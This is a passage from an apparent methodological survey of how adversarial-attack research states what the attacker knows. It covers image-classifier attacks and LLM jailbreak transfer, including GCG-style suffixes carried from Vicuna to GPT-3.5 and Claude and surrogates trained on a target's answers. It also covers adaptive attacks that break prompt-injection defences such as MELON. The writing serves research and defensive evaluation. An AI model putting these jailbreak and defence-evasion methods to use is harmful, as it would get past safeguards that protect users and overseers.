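| Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Several prompts, any success counts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

(The running text gives slightly higher figures for the last row, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

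Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna is "in some sense a distilled version" of it. *Distillation* means training one model to imitate another's outputs. The last row fits this explanation, but the Vicuna row gives it little support, since the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are within three percentage points of one another. PaLM 2's figure is probably too high for a fair comparison, because Zou and colleagues checked eight of its answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. They set the temperature of the OpenAI and Claude models to zero so that each prompt would produce one fixed answer.

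Adding Guanaco, another open model, raised the attack's success rate against Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, a much bigger increase than for GPT-3.5. A link between Vicuna and ChatGPT can't explain that. Zou and colleagues also suspected that Claude's chat page filtered some requests before they reached the model, which may help explain Claude's low rates.

A later test by Chao and colleagues supports the explanation better. They used Zou and colleagues' method to build prompts on Vicuna alone, and these worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, and never on the two Claude models. PAIR had done better against Gemini-Pro than against GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 was not simply the easiest target. But Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI and Google before publishing, so the companies may have protected their newer models against this particular attack.

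Zou and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by training surrogates on the outputs of Claude or GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on those models improved. They report that a surrogate trained on Claude's outputs gave the best results of those they compared, but the results are averaged over several targets and don't show whether the gain was largest on Claude.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran something close to the proposed test on open models. They trained a surrogate on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and on some of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful ones. This training required no harmful requests to the target. In each of three pairs of models from different families, jailbreaks that worked on the surrogate became more likely to work on the target.

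This makes Zou and colleagues' explanation plausible, though it doesn't show how much of the 86.6% came from Vicuna's training. Angell and colleagues compared each surrogate with itself before the extra training, so their result doesn't show whether training on the target's own answers helped more than training on another capable model's answers would have.

### Shared answers and shared training data

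Training a surrogate on the target's answers makes it more like the target, as does training it on the target's own training data, which many image experiments do. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, not on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so in this respect the attack is closer to that of Papernot and colleagues, whose surrogate learned from the target's labels. The main difference is that Papernot and colleagues' attacker had to query the target, whereas ChatGPT's users had already sent the queries and some had published their conversations.

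Keeping the training data secret therefore doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that developers often train open models on the outputs of commercial ones, so attackers can get a suitable surrogate for free. They add that many open models learn from web text similar to that used to train commercial models, so a surrogate could share both training data and answers with its target.

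In the image experiments, the researchers usually trained the target themselves or knew which public dataset it came from, so they could say what it shared with the surrogate. For a closed language model, often only the company that trained it knows this. Researchers may therefore leave a resource out of a paper because they don't know they have it.

*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) deliberately uses such hidden similarities. To attack closed models that accept both images and text, it uses open models from the same developer where possible, such as Qwen2-VL-7B for Qwen-VL-Max. These pairings worked better than random ones. The attacker needs to know who made the two models but not what they share.

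Transfer is much less dependable without a well-matched surrogate. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) concludes that jailbreaks built on open models do not transfer reliably to proprietary ones. Angell and colleagues compared 380 pairs drawn from 20 open models and found no very similar pair with weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. There is less evidence about the newest commercial models. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as its commercial targets.

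### Which interfaces still return probabilities

In early 2024, OpenAI's main API returned the top five log probabilities and accepted logit bias, while Anthropic's API and Google's Gemini API offered neither. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks required these features.

Access has since become less predictable. In 2025, Microsoft listed log probabilities, logit bias and temperature as unsupported for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. Users report the same of OpenAI's own API. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message that GPT-5 models return when asked for log probabilities. But *message.output_text.logprobs is empty when Structured Outputs (json_schema) is enabled in Responses API*, a thread from January 2026, reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 still returned them with reasoning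 turned off.

Google, by contrast, made log probabilities available for Gemini, then apparently removed them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced the feature on Google's cloud platform and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that it had stopped working for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found it missing from 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but still working on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

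These are users' reports about particular models, and companies can change an interface at any time. The reports still show that a "black-box" attack on a company's 2024 model may be impossible against its current one, even if the newer model is no better at refusing harmful requests. A paper that names the model, the date and the interface features it used lets readers check whether the attack is still possible.

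### What a test of a defence should assume

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access: white-box, black-box with scores for every possible token, and black-box with only the final output. An API that returns the top 20 log probabilities falls between the last two.

Whatever level of access the attacker has, the researchers assume that the attacker knows the design of the defended system and has plenty of computing power. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they attacked, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of them. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model will read. In one set of attacks, a language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers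 gave it the methods section of each defence's paper.

The jump from near zero to over 90% cannot be credited to knowledge of the defence alone, because the new attacks also searched much harder than the old ones. The test of MELON, a defence against prompt injection, better isolates the effect of that knowledge. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs, which works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. The same search method succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of its paper and code. Most of the attack's success therefore did not depend on knowing the defence, but a test with an unaware attacker would have missed that this knowledge cuts the attack's failure rate from 24% to 5%.

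Nasr and colleagues also recommend that companies give human testers the details of any defence. In their competition, people with limited information still broke every defence they tried, so withholding the details would not have made those defences safe.

The paper's summary table gives the attack method for each defence but not which of the three access levels the attack used. The appendix explains that the scoring for attacks on five defences, including Circuit Breakers and StruQ, used *perplexity*, which is calculated from token probabilities. The attacks on separate detector programs also received the detector's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal. These choices suit a test of whether a defence can be broken at all, but an attacker who saw only text might do worse.

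### Why the results are hard to compare

Two success rates may not measure the same thing, even when the attackers have identical access. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often have another language model decide. Sitawarin and colleagues found that one version of PAL succeeded against GPT-3.5 18% of the time when they counted only answers that began with a chosen phrase, and 84% of the time when people judged whether the answers were harmful.

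Rando and colleagues also point out that these attacks have no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. Zou and colleagues had seen this as an advantage, because no wording should make a model produce harmful content and so any successful prompt counts. They are right that having no limit makes it easier to say what a secure model should do, but it also leaves researchers without a common limit at which to compare two attacks, or two defences that both sometimes fail.

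*Fair ASR* (2026) proposes limiting the number of calls to the target model, since every attack in its setting needs them and companies restrict them. This helps, but it leaves out the attack's other costs. Against one version of GPT-3.5, PAL needed about 2,800 queries per success and an attack called TAP needed 23. PAL was still cheaper, at $0.40 per success against $1.34, because TAP also paid for an expensive model to judge its attempts. The limit also counts a call that returns only text the same as one that returns 20 probabilities.

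When a model is closed, there is also no way for anyone outside the company to be sure what was tested. Rando and colleagues note that companies update models without announcing it, and that an API may include filters as well as the model. If an attack fails a month later, the model may have changed, or the company may have added a filter that blocks that prompt. Open models avoid this problem, but a researcher who uses one to stand in for a commercial service has to decide which of the model's probabilities and settings the imagined attacker can use.

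## Guidelines that ask for an explicit threat model

Several groups of researchers have published guidelines that ask authors to state explicitly what the attacker knows. Most of the advice is for people who build defences, and there is little evidence about how many follow it.

### What the guidelines ask for

After breaking most of the 2018 defences they examined, Athalye and colleagues gave advice on testing the next ones. They complain that authors use "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different threat models, often with several meanings for one word. They decline to define the words "yet again" and list what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

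- the model's architecture and weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- any random choices the defence makes, where the attacker might know the actual values or only how the defence draws them;
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may send queries, and whether the answers include scores or only the top label.

This list covers three of the four items in the tuple of Demontis and colleagues and adds the form of the target's answers. It omits the input features, probably because all nine defences protected image classifiers, whose features everybody knows. A malware researcher who followed the list exactly could still fail to report that the attacker knew the features, as MalGAN's attacker did.

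Athalye and colleagues also argue that any convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. They see no point in limiting the attacker's computing power, because a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

The guidelines call for claims that others can test, such as 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has "full white-box access". This example still relies on a label, but the label is clear there because the paper has already defined a white-box attacker as one with the architecture, the weights and the defence, but not the values of the defence's random choices. The definition doesn't mention the training data. If another paper copied the sentence without the definition, readers wouldn't know whether the attacker has that data.

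A year later, Carlini and colleagues asked for a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal might be to cause any error or one particular error. The owner of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malware that passes as harmless. Capabilities include how much the attacker may change the input. For knowledge, Carlini and colleagues recommend following Kerckhoffs' principle and stating what the attacker knows about any randomness. They also point out that papers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker can change the model's input features directly, which is often false for malware.

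Even these guidelines keep the old labels. Carlini and colleagues describe black-box access as "no knowledge of the model", but they count access to the training data as one of its varying degrees. An author could cite them to justify calling an attack black-box when the surrogate is trained on the target's data, but would still have to disclose the shared data.

Carlini and colleagues end their advice with a long checklist, which they call "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not pass them all. The warning makes sense for the experiments on the list, since the right attacks to try depend on the defence. It makes less sense for the threat model, because no defence is better off without one. Carlini and colleagues seem to agree, since they class a missing threat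 model among the flaws that can invalidate a paper's claims.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, and every paper had at least three. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends the list, which includes inappropriate threat models. This pitfall is different from failing to say what the attacker knows, because an author can describe an inappropriate threat model in full.

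Another of the ten pitfalls, *data snooping*, comes closer to covering an unstated resource. It means training a model on data that would not normally be available in practice. Arp and colleagues mainly mean test data that leaks into training, but a surrogate trained on a company's private photographs also fits the definition.

### How well authors follow the advice

Richards and colleagues, who varied how much data the surrogate and target shared, state their threat model in full. Their attacker wants any wrong prediction and may change each pixel value by up to ε. The attacker can send altered images but sees no response, and does not know the target's training data or its exact classes. The researchers concede that the surrogate has the target's architecture, and explain that many developers build on the same standard networks. The attacker gets only one attempt, since a failed attack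 might alert the defender. Readers can dispute these assumptions without having to guess what they are. Richards and colleagues took the format from a 2014 paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, so their clarity is not evidence that the later guidelines worked.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did use the later guidelines in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*. Their defence is a form of adversarial training in which a second neural network learns to produce the altered images. In an appendix, they answer Carlini and colleagues' checklist item by item. Next to "State a precise threat model", they write that they have no detector, no denoiser and no hidden gradients, and that their model is unaware of how the attacks work. These statements describe only the defence and omit the attacker's goals and knowledge.

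The main text explains that a white-box attacker can access all the target's parameters and a black-box attacker cannot, and it limits the change to 0.031. Another appendix adds that the black-box attacker's surrogate has the target's architecture. The threat model is spread over three places, of which the checklist answer is the least useful. This did little harm here, because the defence adds nothing to the finished classifier, and an attacker with the classifier's parameters can compute the exact gradient.

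Not everyone follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues against relying on attackers who are unaware of the defence. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defence, still defines a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the model or "the presence of any defense system".

These are single cases, and counts of how many papers state their threat model seem to be rare, but there are counts for some other practices the guidelines recommend. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of defences that use generative adversarial networks, found that 17 of 231 experimental studies (7.4%) had made code or other materials public and 31 (13.4%) had tested the effect of removing part of the method. By comparison, four of the nine defences in the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues came with complete source code. Describing an attacker takes much less work than releasing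 code, so authors may do it more often, but these figures are not evidence that they do.

### The looser standard for attack papers

Carlini and colleagues' checklist is for testing defences and gives little help to someone attacking an undefended model. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers also judge attack papers less strictly than defence papers.

Their main example is again the attack on the hospital-records detector in *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (Xu et al., 2023). The attacker makes extra requests to cover up the one for the target record. When the attacker could see the whole access log, the attack succeeded 77% of the time for the target record and 100% for the covering requests. With a partial view, the rates fell to 70% and 25%. The drop for covering requests is probably more serious, because a flagged covering request would also draw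 attention to the attacker. Even the partial view gave the attacker far more requests than a doctor would see, and it contained no mistakes.

Xu and colleagues, however, had stated their assumptions and run the test with a partial view themselves, so Eykholt and colleagues could check the attack against how hospitals work, and they found it implausible. The paper would have met a rule that required only an explicit threat model. Eykholt and colleagues recommend that attack papers also indicate what a real attacker would need.

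By one count, two leading security conferences in 2023 published 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences against them. This is weak evidence of a double standard, because the count doesn't show how many papers of each kind researchers submitted, and it is easier to demonstrate one working attack than to show that none exists.

Peer reviews provide more direct evidence. At a 2020 machine-learning conference, a reviewer of a rejected defence paper by Jiang and colleagues told them to follow the community's guidelines. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues had already done so, and nobody answered when they asked how to design a stronger attack. The paper's checklist answer on the threat model was poor, at least in the March 2020 version, which may differ from the one the reviewers saw. But the question was reasonable, because Jiang and colleagues could hardly satisfy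 a demand for a stronger attack if the reviewers had none to suggest.

Eykholt and colleagues would also like threat models to account for what the defender can see. They ran the Square Attack 100 times against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and it always succeeded. They then added a detector that compared each query with the last 50 and raised an alarm if two were very similar. With the detector in place, the attack succeeded only 13 times out of 100. An attacker who sent enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones could still succeed almost every time, but would need a good guess at how many past queries the detector checks. A paper that reports such a test should therefore say whether the attacker knows this number.

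### What attackers have in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Their paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar, which opened, according to their slides, with a talk by Grosse about an earlier survey of practitioners. One of their case studies examined a working phishing-page detector. According to Eykholt and colleagues' summary, a few attackers had altered their pages to avoid detection, but they used blurring, cropping and misspelling instead of any published attack.

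*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to programs that monitor networks for intruders. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a program. That is a good reason to worry about simple attacks first, but it does not show that nobody uses gradients, because a company may never notice a successful attack.

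Eykholt and colleagues describe four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, in which the access varied widely:

- A badly configured server exposed the source code and credentials of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. An attacker could have used them to obtain information about its models.
- The email-security company Proofpoint included its filter's outputs in the headers of emails. Researchers collected them and trained a surrogate.
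- Researchers at Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector, on the assumption that users extract the features on their own machines before uploading them.
- Two fraudsters fed fake videos of faces into a Chinese facial-recognition system by bypassing the phone's camera.

Criminals were behind only the last of these cases. Still, the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases suggest that a product can expose its outputs or features, so assuming that an attacker has them is sometimes realistic. Eykholt and colleagues call the Proofpoint attack grey-box, although it also fits their definition of black-box, in which the attacker has limited access and knows neither the parameters nor the training data.

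Grosse and colleagues found in a survey that most companies keep their models and training data from outsiders. They also asked how many queries outsiders may send and compared the answers with 11 published black-box evasion attacks.

| Queries | Respondents who set this limit | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
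| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

(The other 19.1% did not answer.)

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query counts that is rare in practice. The table exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of respondents, more than half of those who allow any queries, allow at least 1,000, which is enough for at least ten of the 11 attacks.

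The survey is harder to reconcile with the minimum that Athalye and colleagues set. When asked about access, 48.1% of respondents said that outsiders could not query their model at all, more than the 36.5% who gave the limit as zero. A threat model without queries would be realistic for these systems, but Athalye and colleagues would find it unconvincing.

The survey also complicates the assumption about training data. Among respondents who kept their training data from outsiders, 47.1% used no public sources, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker who knew those sources could rebuild much of such a dataset without access to the company's copy.

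The survey answers date from 2023 and come mostly from people in Europe and North America, who reported on their own systems. They leave out access that an attacker gains by breaking in. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask whether systems hide their confidence scores but dropped the question as too specific for such a varied group, so the survey can't show how realistic score access is.

### What worst-case tests are for

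One could reply that the attacker in a test need not resemble a real person. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing a model against adversarial examples: to stop real attackers, to find out how badly the model can fail, and to measure how far it falls short of human abilities. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one deliberately. Access to the parameters makes that search more efficient, so it is useful in the test whether or not a real attacker, such as a nurse, could get it.

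This is a good argument for papers that measure robustness, but it does not help a paper that warns hospitals about their staff, because that warning depends on what the staff can do. Carlini and colleagues make a similar distinction in their checklist, which requires a defence that claims to provide security to have a threat model that realistically describes some attacker. They could therefore agree with Eykholt and colleagues on many cases if authors stated the purpose of their tests, which none of the three labels conveys.

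### A model statement

Most of what the guidelines ask for fits in a short paragraph. The example below describes an invented attack on a commercial classifier, meant to warn companies that run similar services. It omits the labels and includes the source of the surrogate's training data and what the researchers could not find out.

> The attacker wants a company's animal classifier to label one cat photograph "dog", and may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker knows the ten class names and the input size, but not the architecture, parameters or training photographs. The attacker trains a surrogate ResNet-50 from scratch on 20,000 photographs from the web. We could not check whether the company trained on any of them. The attacker may send 500 queries, and each returns only the top label, with no score. The attacker knows that the company compresses every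 upload to remove tampering, but not which compression setting it uses.

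## Notations that list what the attacker knows

A paragraph like the one above describes what one attacker knew, but sorting many attacks in a survey or database requires a fixed list of entries. Several researchers have proposed such lists.

The same attack can be labelled in several ways. Suppose the attacker has all the company's training photographs and knows the architecture of its animal classifier. They train a copy from a different random starting point, alter the cat photograph until the copy classifies it as a dog, and submit it without sending any queries first. In the notation of Demontis and colleagues, this attacker has (D, X, f, ŵ). Mądry and colleagues called such an attack black-box, but it is grey-box under NIST's general definitions, and a researcher who follows the DUMB cases could call it white-box.

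### FAIL

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, proposed a scheme named after its four dimensions:

- *Features*: which of the target's input features the attacker knows.
- *Algorithm*: what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.
- *Instances*: which training examples the attacker has.
- *Leverage*: which features the attacker can change.

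Leverage has no counterpart in the tuple. One system that Suciu and colleagues attacked predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, using tweets and public databases of flaws. An attacker can read both but can write only tweets.

In the test attack, the attacker knows every feature, knows the algorithm but not the parameters, has every training instance and can change every pixel. This describes the surrogate well, but FAIL has no dimension for queries, which Suciu and colleagues treat as a limit on the attacker's budget, and no entry for the form of the answers. The algorithm dimension also keeps the old labels, running from black-box to white-box. Suciu and colleagues say the black-box end applies "if the information is public", presumably meaning "secret".

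They also coded earlier papers by whether each one stated the attacker's limits on each dimension and whether it tested them. They marked Papernot and colleagues' substitute-model attack as not specifying features and leverage, because the attack needs full access to the pixels and the paper does not state this. They recorded the attack's queries under instances, although their own scheme puts queries in the budget. Two people coding the same attack could easily put its queries in different categories.

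### What happened when each dimension was restricted

Suciu and colleagues tested an evasion attack called JSMA, which alters pairs of pixels, on a classifier of handwritten digits. The table compares how often the attack fooled the attacker's own model with how often it fooled the target.

| Restriction | Success on the attacker's model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
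| Features: outer 3 pixels hidden | 67% | 3% |
| Features: outer 6 pixels hidden | 86% | 7% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| Instances: 70% of the training set | 93% | 18% |
| Leverage: 18% of the image can change | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage: 41% of the image can change | 80% | 34% |
| Leverage: 62% of the image can change | 80% | 80% |

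An attacker who looked only at their own model would have expected most of these attacks to work. Hiding the edge of the image from the attacker weakened the attacks more than any other restriction on knowledge, and Suciu and colleagues suggest that keeping features secret is a promising defence.

As in the DUMB tests, the drop from the first row exaggerates how much each item helps the attacker, because the restrictions on features, algorithm and instances also replace the target with a surrogate. The test attack would be the right baseline, but the table of results has no row for it. The leverage rows avoid this problem because the attacker apparently still has the target.

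The researchers also tested their own poisoning attack, StingRay, which adds correctly labelled examples to the training data so that the model misclassifies one chosen item. StingRay succeeded against an Android malware detector half the time when the attacker had full knowledge, but at most 12% of the time when the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the features. Against a data breach predictor, it succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% of the time in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

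On images, by contrast, not knowing the architecture barely reduced StingRay's effectiveness. Limiting the attack to fewer pixels slightly improved it, perhaps because the poisoned images then did less damage to the model's other answers. How much each dimension matters therefore depends on the attack and the system, which is a good reason to report all four.

### Suya and colleagues' map of black-box attacks

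Suya and colleagues sorted their 164 attacks by four questions:

- Can the attacker query the target before the final attempt?
- If so, does the target return a label, scores for the top few classes, or scores for every class?
- Does the attacker's data overlap with the target's completely, partly or not at all?
- Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

The answers give a table of 24 cells. Twelve are empty, and most of the attacks fall into a few of the others. Attackers who send no queries mostly have a surrogate trained on data that fully overlaps with the target's. Those who send queries mostly have no data, and receive either labels alone or the scores for every class.

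Eight of the empty cells are for attackers who have plenty of data that only partly matches the target's or doesn't match it at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice. For example, someone trying to fool a medical image classifier can download ImageNet but is unlikely to get images like those the developer used. Most of the remaining gaps concern targets that return scores for only a few classes. Commercial services commonly limit their scores this way (Clarifai's return scores for at most 200 classes), yet the survey found only one attack designed for such targets.

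Suya and colleagues argue that researchers can't fill these cells just by reusing methods from the cells that already have many attacks. An attack that needs every score must be changed to run on only the top few, while a label-only attack will run but ignores the scores the attacker receives. Their own adapted Square Attack performed poorly, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to use these scores well.

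However, some cells are empty because of the sorting rules. Suya and colleagues count an attacker with a ready-made surrogate as having no data, even if somebody else trained that surrogate on all of ImageNet. They also classify this way the work of Richards and colleagues, who trained their own surrogates on large image sets that partly overlapped with the target's. That experiment could arguably fill one of the empty cells. The survey also stops in 2023, so later attacks may have filled others.

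The test attack goes in the cell for no queries, complete overlap and sufficient data. If the attacker downloaded an identical copy instead of training one, the attack would move to the row for insufficient data, even though the altered photograph would be the same.

A bigger problem is that architecture has no entry. "Complete overlap" also covers both the target's own training data and other data from the same distribution. An attacker who guesses the architecture and has only similar photographs therefore shares a cell with the attacker in the test, who knows the architecture and has the actual training photographs. Knowledge of the defence has no entry either, so Mądry and colleagues' copies with and without adversarial training would share a cell despite their very different success on CIFAR-10.

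Still, the map is useful for its main purpose. It puts the plain Square Attack and ODS-RGF in different cells, which is how Suya and colleagues spotted the unfair comparison they re-tested.

### Ordering knowledge by what follows from what

Fenaux and Kerschbaum borrow from cryptography and represent each piece of knowledge as an *oracle*, an imaginary machine that gives the attacker one kind of information. (ENISA uses "oracle" in an unrelated sense, for a type of attack.) One oracle ranks above another if the attacker can efficiently work out the lower oracle's answers from the higher one's.

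Suppose the animal classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog" and 0.03 for "fox". Anyone who sees the scores can work out that the label is "cat", but somebody who sees only "cat" can't recover the 0.90. An attacker with the parameters can compute the scores for any photograph. This gives

O_L ⊏ O_S ⊏ O_M

where O_L returns labels, O_S returns scores and O_M returns the parameters. The symbol ⊏ means that the oracle on its left gives nothing that the attacker could not derive from the one on its right. Some oracles have no order. Scores don't directly give the architecture or the reverse, so an attacker with both has a combined oracle. The label and score oracles also keep count of the queries the attacker has left.

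This kind of ordering can include new cases. For example, an interface that returns the top 20 scores would fit between O_L and O_S, without any argument about whether it is black-box or grey-box.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum group the oracles into four categories:

- *Model*: the parameters, the exact architecture, a list of possible architectures, scores or labels.
- *Data*: the target's training data, other data from the same distribution, or unrelated data.
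- *Training*: the whole training procedure, or facts about it such as the loss function.
- *Defence*: the defence and its settings, its design alone, or a list of defences that might be in use.

They then describe an attack as a game. The defender trains a model. The attacker receives a set of oracles, a rule for which changes are acceptable, such as a limit on each pixel value, and usually a starting image. The attacker alters images until one satisfies the rule, then submits it. The defender checks the image against the real rule, which may differ from the attacker's version, and rejects it if it fails. Otherwise the model classifies the image, and the attacker wins if the answer is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the class the attacker chose. The success rate is the average result over many games.

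Under this setup, an author must specify the rule and the goal as well as the attacker's knowledge, so the label "black-box attacker" is not enough to define the game.

### What their survey found

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, all from 2022 or later, and selected 20 for quality and relevance. None of the 83 used information about a defence. They also found that most of the transfer attacks they studied relied on the target's training procedure to build surrogates, but that the papers assumed this without stating it, which makes the procedure an unstated resource in the terms used earlier.

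The table gives success rates against undefended ImageNet classifiers. The letters mark versions of one attack with different knowledge.

| Attacker's knowledge | Attack | Success rate | What the limit restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | ATA (B) | 100.0% | Number of pixels |
| Parameters | LGV (B) | 97.1% | Each pixel value |
| Parameters, similar data | SSAH (A) | 98.56% | Each pixel value |
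| Parameters, training data | BIA (C) | 97.82% | Each pixel value |
| Scores | Pixle | 98.5% | Number of pixels |
| Labels | MASSA | 99.49% | Total change |
| Possible architectures, training data, training procedure | BIA (B) | 93.48% | Each pixel value |
| Possible architectures, training data, training procedure | ATA (A) | 79.65% | Number of pixels |
| Possible architectures, training data, training procedure | LGV (A) | 72.4% | Each pixel value |

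(The paper's summary gives 95.56% for SSAH (A), but its detailed results give 98.56%, which fits the accompanying score.)

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, since BIA (B) comes close to the attacks that use the parameters. But the limits on how much each attack could change an image differ too much for a firm ranking. BIA (B) could change each pixel value by up to 10/256, ATA (A) could change 1,024 pixels by any amount, and the LGV paper didn't specify its limit. The label-only attack even beats the one with scores, although an attacker with scores could ignore them and run the label-only attack. Three attacks with the same knowledge also differ by 21 percentage points.

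Comparing two versions of the same attack removes some of these differences. Without the parameters, BIA lost about 4 points, ATA 20 and LGV 25. But the versions were also tested against different classifiers, so these figures are still rough.

The success rates also include images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. ResNet-50, for example, misclassified about 24% of unaltered images. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore propose a second measure, s² − b², where s is the success rate and b is the error rate on unaltered images. An attack that did nothing would score zero, while BIA (B) against ResNet-50 scores 0.9556² − 0.2439², or about 0.85.

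### The scheme applied to its own example

The test attack should be easy to write down in this scheme. The entry would list the exact architecture, the training data and the whole training procedure, with no defence information if the target has no defence. This scheme describes what the surrogate shares with the target more fully than any other.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's worked example covers the attacks in Mądry and colleagues' paper, including a transfer attack that uses a separately trained copy of the target model. They list the attacker's model knowledge for this attack as "Scores & Architecture". But they define score access as sending inputs to the target and reading its scores, which a transfer attack does not seem to need.

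Mądry and colleagues describe transfer in a way that better fits a query attack, which may explain the confusion. But Fenaux and Kerschbaum list no scores for the attacker whose surrogate has a different architecture, even though that attack works in the same way.

Two other entries are doubtful. For the basic white-box attack, the table lists no knowledge of the defence, but the description after it includes full awareness of the defence. For the copy without adversarial training, the table lists knowledge of the target's original training procedure but not of the defence. The defence here is part of that procedure, so an attacker who knew the procedure would also know the defence.

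These mistakes show that a precise notation is hard to use, even for the people who designed it. But they are much easier to find than mistakes in a one-word label such as "black-box", which doesn't specify what to check. A reader who sees "Scores" can look for the step that uses the target's scores.

### Scenario codes and longer names

Some researchers have tried simpler replacements. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, declare ten scenarios for attacks on tabular data, such as loan applications. Each has a letter for access to the model and data:

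| Letter | Access to the target | Data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full | Whole training set |
| B | Queries | Whole training set |
| C | None | Whole training set |
| D | None | Part of the training set |
| E | None | Other data from the same distribution |

The number that follows is 1 if the attacker knows the rules that valid data must obey and 2 if not. In a loan application, for example, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. If an attacker's application breaks such a rule, the system can reject it without running the model.

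Knowing the rules mattered more than knowing the training data. Transfer attacks failed completely when the attacker didn't know the rules. When the attacker did, a surrogate trained on similar data was enough to attack undefended models for credit scoring and phishing detection, but not botnet detectors. FAIL touches on such rules in its leverage questions, which cover the side effects of each change, but the image schemes have no obvious place for them.

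Codes like "C1" are short and easy to compare, but they are only useful if an attack fits one of them. The test attack doesn't, because the attacker doesn't know the architecture in scenario C and knows the parameters in scenario A. The definitions may not match the attacks either. Scenario B's attacker receives only the target's "binary output", but the attack that Simonetto and colleagues run in this scenario uses the target's probabilities. Elsewhere they say that a querying attacker can obtain the model's raw outputs, so this looks like careless wording rather than an attempt to make the attack seem stronger.

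Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) instead use longer labels in *FRAME*, an automated tool that asks a company about its system and ranks the attacks it faces. For a program that scores product reviews, the highest risk was a "Black-Box Interactive Decision-Based Evasion/Misclassification Attack", which shows that the attacker sends queries and sees only decisions. The next highest was a "Black-Box Transferable Evasion/Misclassification Attack (Using Surrogate Data)", in which the attacker trains a surrogate on public reviews.

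The second name would not fit the test attack, because the attacker there has the real training data. It also conflicts with the appendix, where Shapira and colleagues call access to surrogate datasets grey-box.

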